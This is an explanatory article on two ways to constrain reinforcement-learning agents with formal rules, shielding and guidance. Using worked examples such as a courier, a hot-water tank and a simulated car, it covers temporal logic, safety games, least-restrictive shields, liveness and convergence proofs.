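# Shielding and guiding: two ways to constrain a learned agent with logic

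## What is the difference between shielding and guiding?

Shielding and guidance are two ways of using a formal rule, such as "never crash", to constrain an agent that learns by trial and error. A shield is a component outside the agent that blocks or replaces actions that could break the rule. Guidance leaves every action available and uses the rule to change what the agent learns, through its rewards, training loss, action preferences or exploration. Both belong to safe reinforcement learning, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines as learning policies that earn a high return while respecting safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes".

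### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes the state of its environment at each time step and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. A policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action.

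The agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The action value, or Q-value, $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following a given policy, usually the best one. An agent that knew the best policy's Q-values could just take the highest-valued action in every state, and many learning algorithms estimate these values.

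Reward lets an agent make up for a bad outcome with enough good ones. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, describes a robot that collects empty cans. It gets a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Nothing in this set-up forbids a flat battery, so if searching turns up enough cans, the policy with the highest return keeps searching on a low battery and occasionally needs a rescue.

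In the ledge example, a smaller case, a courier chooses between two routes to deliver a parcel. The ledge gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 the courier crashes and gets 0. The road always gives 8. There is one decision and no discounting, so each route's Q-value is its average reward, which is $0.9 \cdot 10 + 0.1 \cdot 0 = 9$ for the ledge and 8 for the road. The unconstrained optimum is the ledge, while the best policy that never crashes takes the road and gets 1 less on average.

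The courier has to learn these numbers by exploring, which means trying actions whose outcomes it can't yet predict. In $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration, a common method, the courier takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value most of the time and a random action with some small probability $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a courier that has already learned the right values takes the ledge on 95% of deliveries and crashes on 9.5% of all deliveries. Early on, the courier may have no evidence that the ledge is dangerous, because there is roughly a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) that its first ten trips along the ledge all go well. García and Fernández point out that most exploration methods don't account for the risk of the actions being tried.

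### Stating the rule

In the courier's reward a crash is a missed payment and nothing worse. Anyone who wants to forbid crashes outright has to state that separately, and the usual language for doing so is linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, meaning the sequence of facts that hold at step 0, step 1, step 2 and so on. Formulas combine basic propositions ("crash", "delivered") with the ordinary connectives "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$) and "or" ($\vee$), plus four temporal operators: $\mathbf{G}$ for "always", $\mathbf{F}$ for "eventually", $\mathbf{X}$ for "at the next step" and $\mathbf{U}$ for "until". So

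$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg \mathit{crash} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbf{F}\,\mathit{delivered}$$

mean that no crash ever happens, and that the parcel arrives at some point.

"Never crash" is a safety property, which means that something bad never happens. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact definition, in which every violating trace has a finite "bad prefix", a beginning that makes the trace a violation however it continues. For the courier, any trace up to and including a crash is a bad prefix. "Eventually delivered" is a liveness property because it requires something good to happen eventually. No finite run can prove that it has been violated, since the parcel might still be delivered later.

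Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in *Communications of the ACM*, gives the example of a drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes. This is a safety property because after 30 minutes the failure is final. Many rules mix the two kinds, and any temporal-logic constraint splits into a safety part and a liveness part, as *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) notes. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes the driving rule "stop at a red light until it turns green". The safety part is that the car doesn't move off on red. But the standard definition of "until" ($\mathbf{U}$) also requires the light to turn green at some point, so a car that waits forever at a broken light violates the formula too, even though it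 never moves off on red.

The split matters for shields because blocking actions can prevent a bad thing but can't, on its own, bring about a good one. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, partly remedy this with shields that keep the agent out of dead ends from which the goal is unreachable. If the agent also keeps trying every allowed action in the states it keeps returning to, it eventually reaches the goal, though there is no upper limit on the number of steps.

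### Keeping track of the rule

"Never crash" is easy to check one state at a time. Other rules depend on history. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, work through a hot-water tank whose inlet valve wears out if it switches too often. Part of their specification reads

$$\mathbf{G}\big((\mathit{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\mathit{close}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,\mathit{close} \wedge \mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,\mathit{close})\big).$$

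With one step per second, this means that if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for the two seconds after that. Suppose the tank is half full and the valve is closed. Whether the agent may open the valve depends on how long it has been closed, but a state made up of the water level and the valve's position doesn't include that information.

The fix is to run a small automaton alongside the environment, a machine with finitely many states that takes one transition for each new observation. Five states are enough for the valve formula: open, closed for one second, closed for two, closed for three or more, and an error state. The automaton starts in the "three or more" state because the formula doesn't restrict the valve until it has been open. If the valve opens after being closed for only one or two seconds, the automaton moves to the error state and stays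 there. Two states are enough for "never crash". Every safety formula in LTL has an automaton like this, which reaches its error state on exactly the bad prefixes. Liveness needs a different test, and Zhang and colleagues use a kind of Büchi automaton, in which a run satisfies the formula if it passes through certain marked states infinitely often.

Pairing the two gives the product MDP. Its states are pairs $(s,q)$, where $s$ is the environment's state and $q$ the automaton's, and its transition probabilities are

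$$P^{\times}\big((s',q') \mid (s,q),a\big) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } q' = \delta(q, L(s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $L(s')$ is the set of propositions true in $s'$ and $\delta$ is the automaton's transition function. The environment moves as it did before and the automaton follows. What this buys is that the rule becomes a matter of the present state again: "never break the rule" turns into "never enter a pair whose second half is the error state". Nobody needs to build the whole product in memory. As *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) observes, a program can simply update $q$ at every step. A policy that takes $q$ as an input also has an indicator of progress through the task, as *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) points out, which matters when a task has several stages.

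Shields and guidance methods can both start from this construction. They differ in what they do with it.

### Blocking an action or changing a preference

In each pass through the training loop, the agent receives the state, computes a preference over actions and proposes one. The environment executes an action and returns a reward and the next state, and the learning algorithm then updates the agent. Ordinarily the executed action is the one the agent proposed. A shield can replace the proposed action with a different one, or limit which actions the agent can choose from before it proposes one.

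For a deterministic policy, *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a compact definition. A shield $\nabla$ assigns to each state a set of allowed actions, and the shielded policy $\pi_\nabla$ satisfies two conditions:

$$\pi_\nabla(s) \in \nabla(s), \qquad \text{and if } \pi(s) \in \nabla(s) \text{ then } \pi_\nabla(s) = \pi(s).$$

A shield ensures that every executed action comes from the allowed set, and it leaves the agent's choice unchanged if that choice is already allowed. For the courier under "never crash", the allowed set contains only the road. A pre-shield gives the agent this set before it chooses. A post-shield checks the agent's proposed action before it reaches the environment and replaces the ledge with the road. With either shield, the courier never takes the ledge, from the first delivery on, provided that the shield's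 model correctly identifies where crashes can happen.

Guidance changes the quantities that the agent uses to learn or to choose actions. Zhang and colleagues start from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that adjusts a neural network's action probabilities in limited steps. Their automata run alongside a driving simulator and emit a cost whenever the car breaks a rule. A multiplier sets how much the costs count against the reward in the training update, and it grows while the costs stay above a set limit. The car can still make a forbidden move, but training makes that move less likely in future.

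*Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (Murari, Veronese and Meli, 2026) acts more directly on the agent's choice of action. One of its two methods multiplies the probability of each action that the logical rules recommend by a factor of at most 2, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. The factor shrinks towards 1 during training. If the courier is equally likely to take either route and a rule recommends the road, a factor of 2 raises the road's probability to two thirds and lowers the ledge's to one third. The courier still crashes on about one delivery in thirty.

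If that mild factor were 0 on the ledge, the result would be a pre-shield, so a method's place in the loop doesn't by itself determine whether it shields or guides. Spieker (2021), in *Constraint-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, describes scores that multiply the network's outputs just before the agent chooses. Graded scores only shift the probabilities, while scores of 0 and 1 forbid some actions outright. The difference is whether a forbidden action can still reach the environment. By this test, Murari and colleagues are a bit loose when they remark in a footnote that setting $\eta = 1$ in their other method "would introduce shielding". That method adds a loss term that pulls the network towards the recommended actions with confidence $\eta$, but the term only shapes the network. The courier would still draw its action from that network, and if the network gave the ledge some probability,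 nothing would stop the courier from choosing it.

The idea of blocking came from outside machine learning. In Ramadge and Wonham's supervisory control theory, from the 1980s, a supervisor enables or disables events and the controlled system picks among the enabled ones (Reniers and Cai, 2024, *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*). Later work on runtime enforcement produced monitors that halt a running program or edit its actions. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) designed shields for hardware that correct an erroneous output "only if necessary, and as little as possible". From 2017 on, researchers including Alshiekh and colleagues attached shields to learning agents.

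### Safe when, and best among which policies?

Writers on safe reinforcement learning often conflate three questions: whether the agent follows the rule during training, whether the final policy follows it, and what the final policy is supposed to outperform.

Let $\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n$ be the policies that an agent uses during training. Carr and colleagues' problem statement requires every policy to satisfy the rule, but only the last, $\pi_n$, to maximise the return. A shield applies to the whole sequence. A courier that learns only from a penalty for crashing can't meet this requirement, because it has to crash at least once before it can learn from the penalty, though that may not matter at all if the courier is simulated.

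Whether an agent keeps the rule after training is a separate question from whether it keeps it during training, and a good reward doesn't settle it. *Minigrid* is a family of small grid worlds for testing agents. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on a version with slippery ground and lava, where the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and -1 for slipping into the lava. The unshielded agent settled at a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. A guided courier, on the other hand, may crash a dozen times while learning and then always keep to the road once it stops exploring. For a shielded agent, the answer also depends on whether "the final policy" includes the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues state that their post-shield has to stay on after training, because the agent may still propose unsafe actions.

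Then there is "optimal", which always means best within some set of policies. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write the constrained problem as

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi} \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr{}_{\pi}(\text{the rule holds}) \geq 1 - p,$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return and $p$ is the probability of violation that the designer will tolerate. With $p = 0$ the answer for the courier is the road, at 8. That is the best safe policy. With $p = 0.1$ the ledge qualifies, and the answer goes back to 9. An author who proves that a method "converges to the optimal policy" could mean either number.

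Changing the measure of success can also change which policy is optimal, even when the set of policies stays the same. García and Fernández reproduce an example by Heger in which one policy has an expected return of $311 + 2\gamma$ and a worst-case return of $44 + 2\gamma$, while another has $310 + 2\gamma$ for both, so the first is optimal by expected return and the second by worst-case return. Under the worst-case measure, the courier would choose the road even without a rule about crashes, because the ledge can return 0. A shield keeps the measure the same and reduces the set of policies. If it is more cautious than the rule requires, it may exclude the best safe policy.

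## How does a shield decide which actions to block?

How strict a shield is depends on how its designer computes the allowed actions. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a method that runs once, before training. The designer combines the rule with a rough model of the environment into a game against an imagined opponent, then works backwards from the states that violate the rule. The shield blocks any action after which the opponent could force a violation, and allows all others. This guarantees that the agent never breaks the rule, as long as the model is right.

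### From a rule to a game

The hot-water tank, whose inlet valve wears out if it switches too often, holds up to 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the valve, and the full rule has four parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\mathbf{G}(\mathit{level} > 0)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{G}(\mathit{level} < 100)\\
&\wedge\;\mathbf{G}\big((\mathit{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\mathit{close}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,\mathit{close} \wedge \mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,\mathit{close})\big)\\
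&\wedge\;\mathbf{G}\big((\mathit{close} \wedge \mathbf{X}\,\mathit{open}) \rightarrow (\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,\mathit{open} \wedge \mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\mathbf{X}\,\mathit{open})\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line means that the tank never runs dry and never fills up completely. The two lines below it mean that the valve keeps its new position for three seconds after each switch. As before, an automaton tracks the rule, but it now counts the seconds after switches in both directions.

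The designer also needs an abstraction, a simplified model that covers everything the real environment can do and possibly more. For the tank, a few inequalities are enough. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The model includes no probabilities or rewards. The agent has to learn by trial and error how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, but the shield's model leaves this out because it has no bearing on the rule. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about a delivery drone, whose shield can ignore the temperature and even the destination.

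An observer function maps each state of the MDP to a label, such as a water level. The abstraction is a second automaton that reads these labels and the agent's actions. The abstraction is valid if no trace that the MDP can produce leads it to its own error state. A finite abstraction can therefore represent an MDP that has infinitely many states or that the designer knows only approximately.

Pairing the two automata gives a product much like the product MDP, except that an opponent's choices replace the transition probabilities. At each step the agent's side picks an action and the opponent picks what the environment does, from everything that the abstraction permits. Write $T(s,a)$ for the set of states that can follow action $a$ in state $s$. For the courier,

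$$T(\mathit{start}, \mathit{ledge}) = \{\mathit{delivered}, \mathit{crashed}\}, \qquad T(\mathit{start}, \mathit{road}) = \{\mathit{delivered}\}.$$

The game does not include the crash probability of 0.1. A ledge with a one-in-a-million chance of a crash would give the same game, so shields of this kind can be very conservative. Other shields use probabilities for this reason.

If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the game moves to a "paradise state", in which the agent's side has already won. Without this convention, the opponent could win by filling the tank at 50 litres a second, and no shield would exist. As a result, the shield's guarantee holds only if the abstraction is correct.

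The tank's game has 602 states, probably from combining six timing states for the valve with a hundred water levels, then adding the error state and the paradise state.

### Working backwards from failure

Let $W_0$ contain every state of the game except the error state. The algorithm then shrinks this set round by round:

$$W_{i+1} = W_i \cap \{\, s : \text{there is an action } a \text{ with } T(s,a) \subseteq W_i \,\}.$$

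A state survives a round if at least one action leads back into the set whatever the opponent does. Each round therefore removes the states from which the opponent can force a failure one step further ahead. Since there are finitely many states, the process stops, and the set $W$ that remains is the winning region. With a backward traversal of the game graph, the computation takes time linear in the size of the graph. The allowed actions in a state $s$ of the winning region are then

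$$\nabla(s) = \{\, a : T(s,a) \subseteq W \,\}.$$

Suppose the tank's valve has been open for two seconds and the level is 98. Closing the valve would break the wear rule. Keeping it open may add 2 litres, which would break the level rule. Neither action is safe, so the first round removes this state. The second round removes the state in which the valve has been open for one second and the level is 96, because the valve has to stay open and the opponent can raise the level to 98.

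Suppose the level is 94 and the valve has been closed for a long time. Opening it could lead to the state that the second round removed, so the shield blocks that action. The present state is still in the winning region, because the agent can leave the valve closed. At 93, the worst case after opening is 95, 97 and then 99, which is just within the limit. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield therefore forbids opening the valve above level 93. Similar arithmetic gives a lower limit. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, during which the tank may lose 3 litres, so the shield doesn't let the agent close an open valve below level 4.

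A shield that looked only one step ahead would let the agent open the valve at 94, since the level can only rise to 96 in the next second. Two seconds later there might be no safe action left. All physical systems with momentum have this problem. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked but unable to avoid a crash if moving fast. A shield has to make a fast car brake long before it gets that close.

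The shield does not need to look ahead in this way for the courier's single decision, but it would if the map changed slightly. Suppose a one-way bridge leads to a junction where the only way on is the ledge. Crossing the bridge is harmless in itself, but the shield blocks it because the opponent can then force a crash.

### Shielding before or after the choice

A pre-shield and a post-shield use the same winning region. The shield keeps track of the current game state, updates it after every executed action, and computes one of two functions:

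$$
\sigma_{\text{pre}}(s) = \nabla(s), \qquad
\sigma_{\text{post}}(s,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \in \nabla(s) \\ f(s,a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

Here $f$ is a fallback function that picks an action from $\nabla(s)$. Alshiekh and colleagues let it be arbitrary but fixed. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* lists more deliberate choices, such as braking, taking the action with the lowest risk, or taking the safe action with the highest Q-value.

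Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent propose a ranked list $(a_1, \ldots, a_k)$ instead of a single action. The shield executes the first action on the list that belongs to $\nabla(s)$ and uses the fallback only if no listed action is safe. In one of their experiments, a simulated car chooses among eight headings. With a ranking, such a car could take its second or third choice instead of the arbitrary heading a plain post-shield might impose.

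A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, while a post-shield works with any learning algorithm, and even with a policy that no longer learns. Some authors instead use "pre-shielding" for shielding during training and "post-shielding" for shielding a trained policy.

### Why the shield is correct and blocks no more than it must

A short induction shows that the shield is correct. If the game starts in the winning region, it stays there, because every state in the region has at least one allowed action and every allowed action leads to another state in the region. The agent therefore always has an allowed action and never reaches the error state. This holds however the agent chooses among the allowed actions, so a courier that picks at random is as safe as a trained one. If the game starts outside the winning region, no shield can give an absolute guarantee,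 and the designer has to weaken the rule or refine the abstraction.

To prove minimal interference, suppose that the shield blocks action $a$ in state $s$. Then some state in $T(s,a)$ lies outside the winning region, and from there the opponent can force a violation in finitely many steps. Alshiekh and colleagues construct a second MDP in which everything the abstraction permits happens with positive probability. This MDP fits the abstraction and everything the agent has seen so far, so the designer can't rule it out as the real environment. In this MDP, once the agent has taken $a$, a violation has positive probability whatever the agent does next. Any shield that allowed $a$ would therefore fail in at least one environment that it has to cover.

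So the shield is the least restrictive one for every environment that fits the abstraction, but it can be stricter than the actual environment requires. If the tank's real inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres a second, opening the valve at 94 is safe, since the level can only reach 98.5 before the valve may close again, but the shield still blocks it. A coarse abstraction takes less work to build and solve, but it leaves the agent with fewer options.

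A least restrictive shield also requires a single largest set of safe choices. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) recall from control theory that such a set exists for safety properties. Two safe controllers can be combined by allowing, in each state, every action that either of them allows. Whatever the opponent does, at least one of the two controllers can handle the next state, so the combination is also safe. Combining all safe controllers this way gives the largest one, which allows exactly the actions in $\nabla(s)$. When the shield blocks an action, Corsi and colleagues replace it with the safe action closest to the proposed one, but they note that this doesn't guarantee good long-run performance and that choosing the best replacement is an unsolved problem.

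A good shield has to enforce its rule as well as keep interference low. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) counts an interference whenever a post-shield overwrites an action or a pre-shield rules out the action that an unrestricted agent would have taken. By this measure, a "transparent" shield that allows every action never interferes, but it generally fails to enforce the rule.

### Why liveness is harder

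If the courier can also wait at the start and the rule is "eventually delivered", it is unclear when the shield should intervene. However many times the courier has waited, it can still take the road, so any intervention may be premature because the courier might have set off by itself a moment later. But if the shield never intervenes, the courier may wait forever and break the rule.

The argument about combining controllers fails here. "Wait at most five times, then take the road" satisfies the rule, and so does the same policy with any other number. A shield that allowed everything any of these policies allows would let the courier wait forever and never deliver. There is no largest set of safe choices, so there is no least restrictive shield in the earlier sense.

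If there is no deadline and the agent doesn't explore thoroughly, the shield has to push the agent to make progress. One approach penalizes both violations and interventions and weighs the penalties against each other. In *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), the shield instead pushes harder over time. It adjusts a trained policy's action probabilities according to three kinds of marks. Unsafe actions get probability 0. Actions that the agent may take only finitely often lose probability each time the agent takes them. The third kind marks groups of actions that make progress. If the agent keeps returning to a state where such an action is available and doesn't take one, the shield raises the probability of the whole group.

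Suppose that the courier's trained policy waits with probability 0.8 and takes the road with probability 0.2. After $n$ waits in a row, the shielded probability of taking the road is

$$\frac{0.2 + \gamma n}{1 + \gamma n},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of enforcement. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the road reaches 50% after six waits. The shield also sets to 0 any action whose probability has fallen to a small threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 this happens to waiting after 70 waits, and the courier then has to go. An operator can change $\gamma$ while the system runs, for example to send a robot to its charger more urgently when the battery is low.

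Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded agent satisfies the rule from any state where that is possible. The interference is small only in the sense that, for any fixed number of steps, a small enough $\gamma$ and threshold keep the probability of every course of events that could still satisfy the rule almost as high as it was without the shield. But a small $\gamma$ also means a long wait. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the courier needs 60 waits to reach 50%. For some purposes, a delivery with no useful time limit is hardly better than none, so a designer who can set a deadline probably should.

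Liveness also takes more computation. The algorithm's running time grows as $|Q|^{d + O(1)}$, where $|Q|$ is the number of states and $d$ measures how complicated the condition is, whereas solving a safety game takes linear time.

### What the computation costs

Computing a shield in linear time is fast for small problems. Alshiekh and colleagues computed the tank's shield in less than a second and the simulated car's in two. But the size of the graph multiplies with every variable that matters for safety. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* puts the state of the art at billions of states, but thirty yes-or-no variables already give a billion combinations. The shielding tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* stores every state explicitly, which limits it to small state spaces for now.

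Rules about motion make this worse, because a limit on speed depends on the last two positions, a limit on acceleration on the last three, and so on. Cano and colleagues prove that a shield for a rule that depends on $k+1$ consecutive states needs to store only $k$ of them, and that fewer aren't enough in general. They also solve the limits in order, so the algorithm considers acceleration only for sequences of positions that obey the speed limit. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) saves time by splitting the model into parts and computing their shields in parallel.

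Continuous quantities such as position and velocity have infinitely many values, so designers divide them into a grid of cells and play the game on the cells. To guarantee the result, they must know every cell that an action can lead to, but no algorithm can compute this exactly for general systems. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) estimate it in *Uppaal Coshy* by simulating from sample points in each cell. Their tool handles very general models, but a simulation can miss a rare outcome, so the shield is well tested but not proven safe, and it might allow an unsafe action. The tool also merges neighbouring cells that allow the same actions into a decision tree, which takes much less memory and gives the same answers.

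Corsi and colleagues keep the proof valid by overestimating where each action can lead, but this may block safe actions or fail to find a shield where one exists. A finer grid reduces that risk but takes longer to prepare. For a small wheeled robot, preparation took about three minutes with grid cells 0.10 wide and nineteen minutes with cells 0.06 wide.

Their main concern is a rule that changes while the robot moves. The robot sees only a square around itself, and new obstacles keep coming into view. With 400 cells in the square, there are $2^{400}$ possible arrangements of obstacles, far too many to prepare a shield for each. They compute one shield per cell in advance. At run time they take the shields for the cells that contain obstacles and keep only the actions that all of them allow. One shield may allow only a left turn and another only a right turn, so a further backward pass removes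 the states with no common action. The method treats everything beyond the square as an obstacle. If the robot's position is outside the new shield's winning region, the robot keeps using the old shield, which is safe as long as the obstacles don't move.

This was up to five times faster than computing a new shield at every step. Each update still took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds on a personal computer. The robot's model advances in steps of a tenth of a second, so the robot would often have to stop and wait for the update.

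A shield can also be slow to run, even when the rule stays the same. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 neural networks to steer a particle around obstacles and examined the five best. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verification tool, which checks a network's output for every possible input in a region, found inputs that would make each of them crash, so they still needed a shield. The shield overrode only 5 to 11% of actions, but running it at every step made the computation take 31 to 40 times as long.

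To reduce the slowdown, they run the shield only where verification has failed. They divide the possible inputs into regions, verify the regions where the network appears safe, and group the others into larger blocks so that a program can quickly check whether the current input falls into one. The shield then ran on 29 to 45% of the steps, and the computation took 13 to 22 times as long as without a shield. Verification took about two hours for each network. In a robot navigation task, the slowdown fell from 4.4–4.8 times to 1.5–3.6 times, but they skipped the exact verification there to save time, so the guarantee is only probabilistic. The saving applies only to a finished network, because further training would change the network and void the proof.

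## Does a shield cost the agent its best policy?

A shield can rule out the policy with the highest return overall, but a least restrictive shield still allows the best safe policy. In the ledge example, the shield blocks the ledge, and the courier's best average return falls from 9 to 8. The rule itself causes this loss, which has no upper limit. If the road's return were 1 instead of 8, the same rule would lower the best average return from 9 to 1.

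A least restrictive shield, by definition, never interferes with a policy that already satisfies the rule, so the agent can follow the best safe policy without being corrected. No shielded policy can earn more, since everything the agent does under the shield also satisfies the rule. This only shows that the best safe policy is still available, and the agent still has to find it by trial and error.

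### Why learning still converges

Some learning algorithms have been proven to converge to the best policy of an MDP. Q-learning, which estimates Q-values in a table, does so if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the size of its updates shrinks at a suitable rate. Alshiekh and colleagues extend such proofs to shielded agents by treating the shield as part of the environment. With a pre-shield, the agent faces a new MDP that lacks the blocked actions. With a post-shield, all the actions remain, but some have different effects, so proposing the ledge takes the courier along the road. Either way, the result is an MDP, so the algorithm still converges to the best policy of that MDP.

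The first of the argument's two conditions is that the agent can see the shield's state as well as the environment's. In the hot-water tank, if the agent can't tell how long the valve has been closed, the same proposal to open it will sometimes work and sometimes not, so the environment is no longer an MDP from the agent's perspective. A rule like "never crash" concerns one state at a time, so the agent can often follow it without this extra information.

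The other condition is that the shield corrects actions in the same way throughout training. A post-shield may pick its replacement at random, but the probabilities must stay constant. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies the same condition to a pre-shield's restrictions.

Even when both conditions hold, the agent converges only to the best policy of the shielded MDP. A shield that made the courier stay home every day would meet both conditions, and the courier would converge to a return of 0.

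### From convergence to the best safe policy

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves when the two policies earn the same. It starts from a set of failure states that the agent must avoid with probability 1. The maximal safe set is the largest set of states in which the agent can stay forever, and corresponds to the winning region. As before, the safe actions $\nabla(s)$ are those certain to keep the agent in this set. A perfect safety filter $\phi$ works like a post-shield that allows exactly these actions, so $\phi(s,a)$ is the proposed action $a$ if $a$ is safe and another safe action otherwise.

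Their theorem makes three claims about an agent that trains with such a filter:

- The agent never leaves the safe set during training, whatever algorithm trains it.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges in the filtered environment.
- If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the highest return in the filtered environment, then the same policy, run through the same filter, comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy in the real one.

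The assumptions are strong. The filter must use the exact maximal safe set, and both the filter and the environment's probabilities and rewards must stay fixed over time. Every training episode must start inside the safe set. The second claim also requires that the algorithm's own conditions, such as enough exploration, still hold with the filter in place, and the third requires the filter to stay on after training.

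The proof compares two equations for the highest achievable return $V(s)$ from a state $s$. In the filtered environment the agent may propose anything, and the filter's output determines what happens:

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \Big\{ r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, \phi(s,a)\big] \Big\}.$$

For an agent in the real environment that only ever takes safe actions, the equation is

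$$V(s) = \max_{a \in \nabla(s)} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s') \mid s, a\big] \Big\}.$$

The filter maps every proposal to a safe action, and the agent can take any safe action by proposing it. So as $a$ ranges over all proposals, $\phi(s,a)$ ranges over exactly the safe actions, and the two maxima are equal. Because the discount factor is below 1, each equation has only one bounded solution, so the two solutions are equal. (For continuous actions, the proof uses a supremum instead of a maximum.) Finally, a policy earns the same return in the filtered environment as its filtered version earns in the real one, because the executed actions are identical.

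For the courier, both equations give 8. But in the filtered environment, proposing the ledge is also worth 8, because the filter replaces it with the road. A courier that always proposes the ledge therefore has an optimal policy there, but if someone removes the filter after training, it crashes on one delivery in ten.

In Oh and colleagues' usage, a shield comes from a finite abstraction of the environment, whereas their filters work directly on the original states, which are often continuous. A shield built on a coarse abstraction, like the tank's, may block safe actions. The comparison of the two equations still works, but $\nabla(s)$ now contains only the actions that the shield allows, and the best policy that keeps to those may earn less than the best safe policy.

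The paper presents its result as the first of its kind. For finite environments with an exact model, the result only slightly extends the convergence argument and the proof of minimal interference that Alshiekh and colleagues gave in 2017. The theorem is more clearly new in that it covers continuous states and actions and specifies exactly which return the agent can reach.

### Tests on a simulated car

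Oh and colleagues tested filtered learning on a small simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. In the Goal task, the car drives to a fixed spot without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earns more reward for driving faster around a circle and staying closer to its line, and it must not cross the wall.

Exact methods for computing the maximal safe set stop working at about six continuous dimensions. This car has 40 or 72 sensor readings, so both filters tested here are approximations. The value-based filter uses a neural network's estimate of how safe the situation is. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car can stop without a collision. The rollout-based filter guarantees safety, because a stopped car stays safe, but it may be stricter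 than a perfect filter.

The filtered agents learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for continuous actions. One baseline was SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the episode. The other was constrained policy optimization (CPO), which maximizes the return subject to a limit on expected safety costs. Each method ran with five random seeds.

The agent with the rollout-based filter committed no violations in either task, while the one with the value-based filter committed some, but fewer than either baseline. In the Goal task, both filtered agents reached about the same return as plain SAC, and CPO reached that level only after much longer training. In the Circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter earned a clearly higher return than all the others, including CPO after its extra training.

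These are good results, but they are weaker evidence for the theorem than they look. A violation ended the episode and all further reward, so the unfiltered agent already had a strong reason to avoid the wall. Neither task seems to contain anything like the ledge, where the risky choice has the higher average return. The theorem doesn't imply that a filtered agent will match an unfiltered one in general, and with the courier it wouldn't. A filter also can't raise the highest achievable return, since it only removes options, so the better result on the Circle task must mean that the other agents hadn't found the best policy.

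The safety policy behind the filters also took 2 million steps to train, compared with 100,000 for the Goal task and 150,000 for the Circle task. The violation counts cover only the task training, so they leave out any crashes that happened while the safety policy was learning. The same filter can serve many tasks, which spreads the safety training over them, but someone with a single task and no simulator would not benefit in the same way.

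### When the shield is too strict

The courier and the car both have to avoid failure completely. A designer who tolerates a little risk needs a shield with a threshold, and a threshold that is too low reduces the agent's reward. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this with a simulated drone that delivers a package among buildings on a grid. In each cell, the wind has a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. The shield blocks an action if, even with the safest flying afterwards, the probability of a crash within 20 steps would exceed the threshold $\varepsilon$. The paper uses thresholds of 0, 0.03 and 0.05.

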